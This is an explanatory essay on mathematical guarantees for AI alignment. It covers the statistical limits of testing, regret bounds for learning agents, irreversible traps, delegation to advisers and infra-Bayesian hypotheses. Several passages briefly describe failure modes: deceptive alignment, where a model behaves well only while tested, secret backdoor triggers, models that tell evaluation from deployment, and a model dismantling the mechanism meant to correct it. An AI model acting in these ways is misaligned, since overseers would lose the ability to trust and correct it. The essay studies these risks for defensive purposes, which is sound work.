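# Kinds of mathematical guarantee sought for AI alignment: regret bounds, world-model certificates, compact proofs and heuristic explanations

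## What does a guarantee have to state, and which failures could it exclude?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Most of the evidence that a system does so comes from testing. Developers run the system on many inputs, look for harmful behavior, and retrain or restrict the system when they find some. Several research programs aim for stronger evidence in the form of a guarantee, meaning a mathematical statement about a system's behavior together with the assumptions under which it holds. Theory has made other kinds of engineering safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. But bridge builders had a physics of loads and materials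 to work from, and nobody has yet found its equivalent for neural networks, the large arrays of adjustable numbers, or weights, that underlie current AI systems.

Four programs seek quite different kinds of guarantee. The learning-theoretic agenda, which Vanessa Kosoy leads at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), seeks regret bounds, which are proved limits on how much less a learning agent earns than the best policy in a comparison class would have earned. Guaranteed-safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues defined, seeks certificates that a system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British government programme that Nora Ammann directs, grew out of the same idea. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who have since founded the company Theorem, led the work on compact proofs, which bound the performance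 of one trained network without checking every input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano directs, seeks heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts of a network's structure that yield a best estimate of its behavior and remain open to revision.

### What testing can establish

Suppose a tester runs a system on N independent inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The tester can reject, at 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing at this confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion.

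*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to the public prompt collections that developers use to test language models. One popular collection has 520 prompts, and zero harmful answers to them would rule out only rates above 0.57 percent, or one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would give none on that test 59 percent of the time. Common harms take fewer prompts to rule out, and 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to put the rate below 1 percent.

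Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement for flight software, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester running 10,000 copies in parallel would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Repairing bugs during testing does not make this approach feasible. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the repair records of six programs, whose failure rates fell with each fix, and found that exposing the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They made an exception for slow systems that can be tested much faster than real time. Chatbots partly fit this exception, since a large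 developer can run three million short queries, but running three million independent sessions of an agent that works for days at a time would be much harder.

This arithmetic also assumes that the inputs are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use. Test prompts often come in families built from one template, and answers within a family tend to agree. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones. A mismatch with real use can be a far more serious problem, because harm may occur only on inputs that are very rare in the tests but common in use. In that case a clean result puts no limit on the rate of harm in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a corresponding limit for any method that uses only inputs and outputs. If a trigger for bad behavior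 appears in a fraction ε of test inputs but is common in deployment, then after m tests even the best possible estimate of deployment risk has an error of at least a constant multiple of (1 − ε)^m. For a one-in-a-million trigger and 100,000 tests, that factor is still 0.90.

Better statistics help a little. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) bounds the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure that no earlier test has found. The problem descends from an old one in ecology, estimating the chance that the next animal seen belongs to a new species. A developer can check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the stated confidence level. But the test inputs must be drawn independently from the deployment distribution, or from another distribution whose relation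 to it the developer knows.

Skilled testers choose prompts to elicit harm rather than drawing them at random, and Kaur's calculation accounts for this. Suppose an attack campaign elicits harm from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. One such campaign that finds no harm provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. This is the best case for testing. It depends on knowing both percentages, which requires a reference model already known to be unsafe, and on the model under test reacting to the campaign as the reference did. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for that report, some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behavior accordingly. If a model does this reliably, running more tests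 doesn't help, because even a million clean results would show only how it behaves under test.

### How one guarantee differs from another

Guarantees differ in what they describe. A regret bound describes a learning algorithm and applies to a trained network only if the network carries out that algorithm. Certificates in guaranteed-safe AI cover a whole system, including the hardware and software around the AI and the effects of its outputs on the world. A compact proof covers one set of trained weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed their method so that anyone can rerun the calculation on new weights, but the old bound does not apply to a retrained network.

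The object settles what the statement can range over: inputs to a network, environments in which an agent might find itself, stretches of time, or all networks that a training method might produce. A wide range is useless if the statement is too weak, and much turns on whether it holds in the worst case, for every member of the range, or in the average case, over a stated distribution. Imagine an AI system that fills prescriptions, and compare:

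- For every prescription, the system does not issue a lethal dose.
- On average over prescriptions drawn from a distribution D, the system issues a lethal dose at most once in a million.

The second statement allows a thousand lethal doses a year in a country that fills a billion prescriptions. Those doses could all go to patients with the same unusual pair of conditions, so that every prescription for those patients was lethal. The average over D would also give no protection against someone who learned which prescriptions set off the error and submitted them on purpose, because an attacker does not draw from D. The rule of three always yields a statement of this second kind, with an additional 5 percent chance that the sample misled the tester.

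Worst-case statements are often false or too hard to prove. A single garbled prescription in a trillion would refute the first sentence, and a proof of it has to cover every odd case that the system's inputs allow, even though most of those cases matter little to anyone.

The same choice between average case and worst case arises over environments. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy objects to judging an agent only by its average success over a large collection of possible worlds, because we live in just one. An agent that does very well in 999 of 1,000 equally likely worlds and ruins the other has an excellent average. She wants a separate guarantee for each world in the class. Some statements are average case in one respect and worst case in another. Gross and colleagues bound a network's average accuracy over random inputs by assuming that the parts of the network they cannot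 explain reduce accuracy as much as possible.

A guarantee also has to state its assumptions. Once a conclusion is proved, the remaining doubt is about the premises. Kosoy counts this as the main gain, because a short list of stated assumptions is easier to examine than a chain of informal steps, any of which might hide one. If an assumption is false, the theorem remains true but doesn't protect the system, just as, in Kosoy's comparison, a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is a birthday. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects assumptions to matter more as AI systems take over the writing of proofs, since specifications and assumptions are then what people most need to read carefully.

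Finally, guarantees differ in whether later discoveries can overturn them. One can reject the premises of a correct proof, but its conclusion will always follow from them. ARC's heuristic explanations are defeasible, meaning that someone may point out structure in the network that the explanation left out, and the estimate then changes even though no step was a mistake. ARC accepts this because a proof about a network must allow for every possible interaction among its parts, including those irrelevant to the behavior in question, and ARC doubts that anyone can do this for large networks. It is harder to judge how much confidence a revisable conclusion deserves than how much a theorem deserves, and the answer depends on how thoroughly people have searched for what might overturn the conclusion.

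### The failures at issue

A failure mode is a distinct way an AI system can come to behave harmfully. Eight failure modes matter for comparing the four programs, and the prescription system can illustrate most of them.

A *wrong specification* is a written goal or safety condition that differs from what people want, so a system can satisfy it and still do harm. For example, a rule against lethal doses of any single drug permits a lethal combination of two. With a *wrong model of the world*, the condition may be right, but the mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world is wrong. It might leave out how kidney disease changes a drug's effect, for instance. *Irreversible mistakes* are actions whose damage the system cannot undo, whatever it learns afterwards. They threaten any agent that learns by trial, because it may learn that a dose is lethal only after giving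 it to a patient.

*Distribution shift* is a change in a system's inputs or surroundings between assessment and use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars with a long safe record and start to drive more aggressively around them. *Rare catastrophic inputs* are so uncommon that random testing will probably miss them, but damaging enough to matter, such as a misprint that turns milligrams into grams. They can occur without any distribution shift.

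In *deceptive alignment*, a model behaves well because it expects to be tested or trained, but is disposed to act differently elsewhere. From outside this can look like distribution shift, except that the model detects the change in conditions and exploits it. In a *planted backdoor*, someone who trains or supplies the network makes it misbehave on a secret trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to find without the trigger, which makes them a severe test for any inspection method.

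The remaining failure is a *mismatch between the system analysed and the system deployed*. The mismatch can be tiny. Gross and colleagues reason about real numbers, but computers use rounded ones, so the proofs need an extra component to cover the difference. It can also be large, as when a vendor shows a valid proof about one set of weights and ships another. Ammann lists this among the open problems of her programme, because a regulator who did not produce a proof needs some reason to believe that it is about the product under review.

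A guarantee excludes a failure mode only if that failure would make the guaranteed statement false while all the assumptions hold. If someone proved the first prescription sentence for a given set of weights, covering every input, the theorem would rule out lethal doses from both a backdoor and deceptive alignment, because whatever triggers the behavior, whether a secret phrase or a sign that nobody is testing, has to reach the network as part of some input. A network with a backdoor triggered by ten random words can still satisfy the one-in-a-million bound in the average-case sentence, because that trigger has practically no chance of appearing under any realistic D. Neither sentence rules out a lethal combination of two permitted doses, because neither limits combinations. Both also apply only to the given weights, so they guarantee nothing for a hospital that has installed different ones.

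## What does a regret bound promise about a learning agent?

A regret bound limits how much an agent can lose over a whole run because it started out not knowing its environment. The bound describes the learning algorithm, so it still applies as the agent changes with experience.

To define this exactly, let μ be an environment, meaning a rule (possibly a random one) that determines what the agent observes and earns after each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in the light of everything observed so far. Write U_μ(π, T) for the total reward that policy π earns on average in μ over T steps. A learner A then has regret

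R_μ(T) = max_π U_μ(π, T) − U_μ(A, T),

where the maximum runs over the policies in the comparison class. If the class contains every policy, the best one behaves as if it had known μ from the start, and the regret is the price the learner pays for not knowing it.

Some results instead bound the average of R_μ(T) over a prior, a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in. This average, called the Bayesian regret, can be low even if the agent does disastrously in one environment. With 100 equally likely environments, a Bayesian regret of 5 could mean a regret of 500 in one and zero in the rest.

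A regret bound that grows more slowly than T shows that the agent learns. An agent that always earned 0.01 less per step than the best policy would have a regret of 0.01T, which eventually exceeds any bound that grows like √T. If an agent satisfies such a bound, its average shortfall per step must therefore go to zero.

### A bound for 100 advisers

In the standard example, a learner has N = 100 advisers and makes one decision in each of T = 10,000 rounds. In each round it follows one adviser, then sees the loss, between 0 and 1, that each of the 100 would have caused. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single adviser who did best over all 10,000 rounds.

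The exponential weights algorithm, also known as Hedge, starts by giving every adviser a weight of 1. After each round it multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that adviser's loss and η is a fixed learning rate. It picks advisers at random in proportion to their weights. With N = 100 advisers and T = 10,000 rounds, the best choice of η is about 0.061, and an adviser whose total loss is 100 higher than another's has less than 1/400 of the other's weight. The learner's expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), which is about 152, or 0.015 per round. Running 100 times as long raises the bound on total regret to about 1,517 but lowers the bound per round to 0.0015. Adding advisers raises the bound slowly. With a million advisers and 10,000 rounds, it would be only 263.

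The proof, which appears in a more general form in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012), tracks W, the sum of all the weights. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities confined to an interval, shows that in each round

expected loss ≤ −(1/η) ln(W_after / W_before) + η/8.

When we add up the rounds, each W_after cancels the next W_before, and only the first and last values of W remain. The first is N. The last is at least the final weight of the best adviser, e^(−ηL), where L is that adviser's total loss. The learner's expected total loss is therefore at most

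L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The middle term is the extra loss from taking time to find the best adviser, and the last is the extra loss from overreacting to individual rounds. A higher learning rate reduces the middle term and increases the last. The two are equal, at about 76 each, when η = √(8 ln N / T). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler argument, but its bound is twice as large.

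No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose every adviser's loss in every round is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Any learner then loses 5,000 on average, while the luckiest of the 100 advisers loses only about 4,875, so the expected regret is about 125 whatever the learner does. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that the growth rate √(T ln N) is the best any method can guarantee. Real data are often easier. According to *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013), following whichever adviser has done best so far keeps regret below a constant on easy data, but has no good guarantee on adversarial data.

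The bound of 152 holds for every sequence of losses, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible by an opponent who knows the algorithm, as long as the opponent can't foresee the learner's random picks. This is a big advantage over the rule of three, which needs test inputs that resemble those in use. But the bound is relative to the advisers, so if all 100 would prescribe a lethal dose, a learner that does the same has no regret.

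### Why the learning-theoretic agenda starts here

A regret bound gives the same assurance for any algorithm that satisfies it, so one can use the bound without knowing how the learner works inside. Kosoy looks for alignment results of this type, and treats particular algorithms mainly as a way to prove that some agent can achieve a given bound. If the reward correctly expresses what the users want, a regret bound also limits how badly the agent can serve them.

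*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines learning in the same terms. An agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact, so a regret bound for a class of environments shows which facts an agent can learn and how quickly. Alignment depends on both. For example, a plan in which an AI system learns human values by watching people only works if the observations contain enough information and the system can extract it in a practical amount of time. Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, but humans can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as evidence that intelligent agents have some guarantee of good performance across very different environments.

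In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy says she does not work specifically on deep learning, even though it dominates the field. Her reasons are that nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works, and that the algorithms that eventually produce dangerous AI may be different. She also wants the theory to cover humans, since an AI system that learns people's values has to treat them as agents with goals. Because the theory is so general, its theorems do not yet apply to the systems people use. Nobody has proved that a large language model acting as an agent satisfies a bound like the one for exponential weights.

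The rate in a regret bound matters as much as the bound's existence. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an environment in which the agent types digits into a terminal and earns a reward only after entering a secret password. A wrong guess wastes time but does no other harm. The environment is simple to describe, and an agent that knew the password could reach the reward within a few steps. But a learner has to guess, and it needs about 550 billion attempts on average to find a password of 40 random bits. Its regret eventually grows more slowly than T, but too late to be useful.

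### Errors that the bound leaves room for

A regret bound limits total regret, but not when the losses occur. Suppose a loss of 1 means a wrong answer, the best adviser is never wrong, and the learner has made only ten errors in the first 9,800 rounds. The theorem allows 152 errors by round 10,000, so it does not rule out 142 consecutive wrong answers in the last 200 rounds.

This problem came up in online comments on Paul Christiano's research agenda, which was then to train AI assistants under human supervision and use each generation to help supervise the next. Christiano thought the evidence was consistent with neural networks achieving something like a regret bound in practice, as long as developers kept retraining them as conditions changed. A commenter objected that if a model's regret is 1,000 below the proved limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the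 bound. Christiano considered it extremely infeasible to use up this slack by forcing the model to make all its permitted mistakes during training.

Christiano replied that the slack doesn't matter for average performance. On any long enough sequence of questions, the model does nearly as well on average as the best model in the comparison class. Someone who needed one good result could ask 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny fraction of the training run. The commenter answered that any regret the bound allows but that didn't occur in training could still occur after deployment. The system would then need new human feedback to recover, and people might provide it far too slowly for a fast AI system. Its developers would have to accept a slower system than their competitors' or run it without enough oversight. Christiano agreed that this could happen, as it could with any machine learning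 system. He was fairly optimistic that a model could learn enough from people to stay reliable on any kind of input, but if that failed, he wasn't sure anything formal could be done.

Christiano's reply works where errors do little harm and someone can correct them, which covers a lot of what AI systems do. It doesn't help where a single error is enough to cause a disaster, as Christiano himself had said elsewhere in the discussion. He wrote that the hard case is a model that fails when conditions change by dismantling the mechanism that was supposed to correct it, so retraining can't repair the failure.

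Even a much tighter bound can leave open when errors happen and how much they matter. Suppose we know that one of the 100 advisers is never wrong. A learner can then follow the majority of those who have not yet made a mistake. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining advisers drop out, so the learner makes at most six errors, however long it runs. But the sixth error could still come on the most important decision, after ten years without a mistake.

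### Traps

In the setting described so far, a bad decision loses at most 1 and doesn't affect later rounds. In most real settings, actions also affect what happens later. Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, can then make a useful regret bound impossible.

Suppose a system must choose between two drugs for a patient, one that cures and one that kills, with no information about which is which. It earns a reward of 1 for each of the next T days that the patient is alive. Drug A is the cure in environment 1, and drug B is the cure in environment 2. The system chooses A with probability p.

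- In environment 1 it makes the fatal choice with probability 1 − p, so its regret is (1 − p)T.
- In environment 2 it makes the fatal choice with probability p, so its regret is pT.

The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, whatever the system does. A better learning algorithm can't avoid this, because the system gets its first evidence only when the patient dies. Averaging over a prior doesn't help either. If the two environments are equally likely, the Bayesian regret is exactly T/2 for every p.

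The regret disappears if we describe this situation slightly differently. Suppose there is only one environment, in which a fair coin decides which drug is fatal after the system has started. Even a policy that knows everything about this environment can't predict the coin, so the best policy also kills half its patients, and the system has no regret. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, Bayesian regret counts uncertainty about which environment the agent is in but not randomness inside the environment. Low regret therefore means the agent did about as well as it could have with full knowledge of the environment's rules, but the result may still be terrible.

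Traps affect even idealized agents. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the theoretical agent from which Kosoy's agenda starts, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and maximizes its expected reward. By definition, no agent does better on average over this prior. But the class contains pairs of environments like the two above, so no agent, including AIXI, has a regret bound that covers all of it. One commenter on Kosoy's agenda concluded that we should give up on regret bounds for high-stakes decisions and look for an agent with a good prior instead. Kosoy replied that such an agent's prior can prevent it from acting. If the prior makes it plausible enough that lifting its left arm leads to eternal disaster, the agent will never lift the arm and so never find out that this is false.

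Most of the literature on learning agents makes assumptions that avoid the problem of traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the two usual methods. Some theorems assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each one or compare the agent only with the best policy starting from the state the agent has already reached. Under that comparison, an agent that has killed its patient incurs no further regret, because no policy can now help the patient. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for these settings typically explore at random and will eventually enter every trap they encounter. That makes them unacceptable for tasks such as surgery, although they are acceptable in a simulator.

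### Delegating risky choices

An agent that cannot safely find out which actions are traps could learn this from someone who already knows. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act directly or let an adviser, such as a human expert, act in its place. When it delegates, the agent sees both the adviser's choice and the result.

1. The agent starts with N hypotheses, all equally likely. Each one describes how the environment responds to actions and also how the adviser behaves in every situation.
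2. At regular intervals the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, the agent checks all the hypotheses that it has not discarded. If the adviser would sometimes take this action under every one of them, the agent takes it. If there is even one under which the adviser would never take it, the agent delegates.
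4. The agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the adviser's choice.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a small threshold. If this removes the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 3 until the next interval, and delegates when there are none.

The check in step 3 works because the adviser is assumed never to enter a trap, so any action the adviser would sometimes take is safe. In the two-drug example, the agent has one hypothesis in which the doctor only prescribes A and another in which the doctor only prescribes B. Neither drug passes the check, so the agent delegates rather than guess and risk killing the patient. The doctor prescribes A, which rules out the second hypothesis. After this one delegation, the agent can prescribe A itself.

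The agent generally needs few delegations, because it delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about the adviser, and watching the adviser is then informative. The agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N. Kosoy proves that each delegation reduces this uncertainty by at least a certain amount on average, so the agent can delegate only a limited number of times before nothing is left to learn.

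The theorem makes strong assumptions about the adviser. In every state, the adviser must avoid all actions that destroy long-term value and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε. But the adviser does not have to be good at the task. If ε is 0.01, the adviser may choose a mediocre but safe action almost 99 percent of the time, and the agent will still approach optimal performance by working out which of the safe actions is best. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, an agent that can see the current state, and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth about both the environment and the adviser, a condition called realizability.

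Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so a reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ of its value. The agent's effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Its total regret grows at most like H^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates grows at most like H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret per step falls by a factor of ten, while the agent may delegate ten times as many times in total.

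This guarantee is very weak in practice. The bound also contains a factor that grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With only 100 hypotheses, and with an unspecified constant in the theorem set to 1, the bound is no better than the trivial one until the horizon exceeds nine trillion steps. By comparison, exponential weights with 100 advisers has a nontrivial bound after three rounds. Kosoy expected other forms of the bound to be possible and left them to future work, so the figure reflects this proof more than what an agent could achieve. The theorem also leaves a small chance, which shrinks as the horizon grows, that the agent discards the true hypothesis in step 5, after which its safety check may approve a fatal action.

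I would worry more about the adviser than about the constants.

The assumption that an expert human adviser avoids every trap is most plausible when they work alone, in situations they understand. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, objected in discussion with Kosoy that it may fail once the AI system has started changing those situations. If the system is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands over to someone who doesn't know how reactors work, there is no reason to expect that person's next action to be safe. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and suggested that the adviser and the agent, which learns to act as the adviser might, both keep written records of their reasoning so that either could take over from the other. She had no formal analysis of this idea.

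An agent that can ask an adviser for help also needs some way to generalize from the answers it gets. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general any algorithm must either keep asking for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses allows this kind of generalization, but such a list would be hard to write for the real world, where an agent may never see exactly the same state twice.

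Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, replace the list with the assumption that an action that is right in one state is nearly as good in states close to it. Their agent remembers the states in which it asked for help and what the mentor did there. Before acting, it looks for a nearby state in which the mentor took the same action, and asks for help if it finds none. This gives a regret bound for environments with traps and infinitely many states, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero. Unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

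Regret grows roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For n = 1 the exponent is 3/4, the same as in Kosoy's bound. For n = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per step would take 10²² steps to fall to 0.1. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting the agent with existing data could improve the rate a lot. The agent also has to measure the distance between states perfectly. In practice this means recognizing every unfamiliar situation as unfamiliar, which no current method can do reliably.

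## What remains of a regret bound when the agent's models or goal are wrong?

Kosoy's delegation theorem assumes that one of the agent's N hypotheses is exactly true. Most Bayesian regret bounds share this assumption, called realizability, and without it an agent can go wrong even on a very simple problem. Suppose that before each toss of a coin, an agent can pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. The agent sees every toss, whether or not it buys. It starts with two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 or 0.5, and considers them equally likely. If either is true, the agent soon identifies it by Bayes' rule, and its regret almost stops growing. But suppose the chance is really 0.4. After 100 tosses with 40 heads, the agent considers 0.5 about 4,700 times as likely as 0.2, because it fits the tosses better. So the agent buys every ticket, expecting to gain 0.05 each time, and on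 average loses 0.05. After 10,000 tosses it has lost about 500, and further tosses make it more confident that the chance is 0.5.

Adding 0.4 to the list would solve this problem, but no list is long enough for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that an exact description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. The world also contains the computer that runs the agent, as Steven Byrnes (2021) points out in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, so a complete model would have to include itself. The world also contains people and other AI systems that may predict what the agent will do and act on the prediction.

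Some regret bounds don't need realizability. The bound for exponential weights holds for any sequence of losses, but the learner has to see what every adviser would have lost. The comparison also treats later rounds as fixed, even if a different choice would have changed them. When actions have lasting effects, regret against the best choice in hindsight can be unavoidably large. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Other researchers add a term to the bound for the distance between the truth and the agent's models. That term grows in proportion to T, and the models usually have to be approximately right in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail in some states.

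### Hypotheses that leave some things open

In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of the single distribution used in Bayesian inference. It therefore doesn't have to predict everything, and can leave open whatever the agent is unable to model. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis contains all the distributions that make the odd-numbered bits 0, whatever they predict for the even-numbered ones, so it can be true even if the even-numbered bits come from a process that no computer could reproduce.

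For an agent that makes decisions, a hypothesis M gives each action a a set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. M is true if the actual distribution always lies in M(a), although it may change from round to round and depend on everything the agent has done before. The agent values each action by the worst distribution in its set,

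f_M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of the expected reward under μ,

and chooses the action for which this is highest. This is the maximin rule.

Suppose all the agent knows about the seller's coin is that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

- If it buys the ticket for 0.45, its expected gain is somewhere between −0.05 and 0.15.
- If it doesn't buy, its gain is 0.

The maximin rule compares −0.05 with 0, so the agent doesn't buy. A Bayesian who considers every chance in the range equally likely expects a gain of 0.05 and buys. If the seller also offers a ticket that pays 1 on tails for 0.45, the maximin agent refuses that one too, because the chance of tails may be only 0.4. But it will buy both together, since the pair costs 0.90 and always pays 1. It can also benefit from choosing one of the two tickets at random. Its chance of winning is then one half, as long as the choice can't affect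 the seller's coin, so it gains 0.05 on average whatever the chance of heads. A Bayesian never needs to randomize like this.

People often show a similar caution, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on red less when the ball comes from the second urn, and likewise for a bet on black. No single probability of red can explain both choices, because the probabilities of red and black must add up to 1, but an interval around one half can.

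Learning takes more care, because new information can change which case is worst. Suppose one third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn. The agent wins 1 if it is yellow, and otherwise has to bet on red or black, winning 1 if it is right. Planning ahead, the agent should bet on black, because it then wins on black or yellow, which together have a chance of two thirds. Betting on red guarantees only one third, since there may be no yellow balls. Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, it switches to red because there may be no black balls, even though its original plan had the better guarantee.

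Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by attaching an offset to each distribution. The offset records the value of the branches that the observation has ruled out (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). A distribution with few black balls has many yellow ones and so gets a large offset. With the offset, betting on black is still worth two thirds under every distribution, and the agent sticks to its plan.

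### Regret against a guaranteed value

Regret also needs a new benchmark, because a set of distributions doesn't determine how much the best policy would earn. Appel and Kosoy use the amount that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true set. If V_M is the highest value of f_M(a) over all actions, the regret under M is

R_M(T) = max over θ of [T · V_M − expected total reward under θ],

where θ ranges over every way the world could behave without violating M.

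In the coin example with only the heads ticket on sale, V_M is 0, so an agent that never buys has no regret, even if the chance of heads is always 0.6 and the agent passes up an expected 1,500 over 10,000 tosses. Kosoy describes this as a weaker notion of regret and accepts it in exchange for weaker assumptions.

The agent can do better with several hypotheses. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that the chance of heads is always between 0.5 and 0.7, so that buying guarantees 0.05 per toss. If the chance is always 0.55, both hypotheses are true, and a learner with low regret under each must earn at least about 0.05 per toss, because the more favorable hypothesis sets the higher benchmark. If the chance sometimes drops to 0.45, the more favorable hypothesis is false and the bound guarantees only about 0 per toss. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore learn which of its hypotheses are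 true while staying cautious about whatever they leave uncertain.

The old methods are enough for this small problem. Exponential weights, with "always buy" and "never buy" as its two advisers, has a regret of at most 59 over 10,000 tosses under either hypothesis. The new theory is for problems with too many actions to treat each as an adviser, or in which actions have effects over several steps.

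### What the theorems cover

Kosoy's thesis gives the example of a doctor who adjusts the doses of several drugs every month for a patient with three symptoms. Studies show how the first symptom depends on the doses, apart from an unknown number that differs between patients, and how the third depends on the doses and the other two symptoms, apart from a few more unknown numbers. The second symptom depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. A model of all three would probably be wrong, and there are infinitely many combinations of doses. But the doctor can treat the second symptom as if an adversary chose it, and still learn the unknown numbers for the other two.

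The algorithm, IUCB, starts with all the hypotheses in its class and repeats three steps:

1. It finds the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest guaranteed reward.
2. It takes the best action under that hypothesis again and again, until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
3. It discards the hypotheses that don't fit this average.

The agent either gets the reward that the optimistic hypothesis guarantees or sees outcomes that show the hypothesis was too optimistic. Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, but it grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses and also depends on the geometry of the sets. When there is a clear gap between hypotheses that call for different actions, regret grows only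 logarithmically.

These results require each hypothesis to be a set defined by linear equations about average outcomes, with unknown parameters that enter linearly. For a coin, such equations can fix the exact chance of heads or leave it unrestricted, but they can't limit it to a range such as 0.4 to 0.6. That would take inequalities, and Kosoy reports that simple problems with inequalities often have poor regret bounds.

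Appel and Kosoy's framework allows any closed convex sets. One part of their general bound covers how well the agent can predict outcomes, and the other covers how much reward it may lose on hypotheses that it can't yet distinguish from its predictions. To limit prediction error, the algorithm sets its forecasts like the odds in a betting market, where each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts are wrong. The bettors' total wealth is fixed, so none of them can profit forever. With a million hypotheses and a 1 percent chance of failure, the total prediction error, by the paper's measure, stays below about 19 however long the agent runs. One extra bettor profits when the forecasts are too optimistic about reward.

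For the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, the new bound grows with the number of dimensions instead of its square, so with 100 dimensions it is about 100 times smaller. Appel and Kosoy also cover tasks in which an agent goes through T episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A actions, and an adversary chooses within limits what happens after each action. If rewards are scaled so that an episode is worth at most about 1, regret grows at most like H√(S³AT), again ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, the new bound beats the trivial bound of T after about 500,000 episodes. With 1,000 states instead of 10, it takes about 500 billion episodes.

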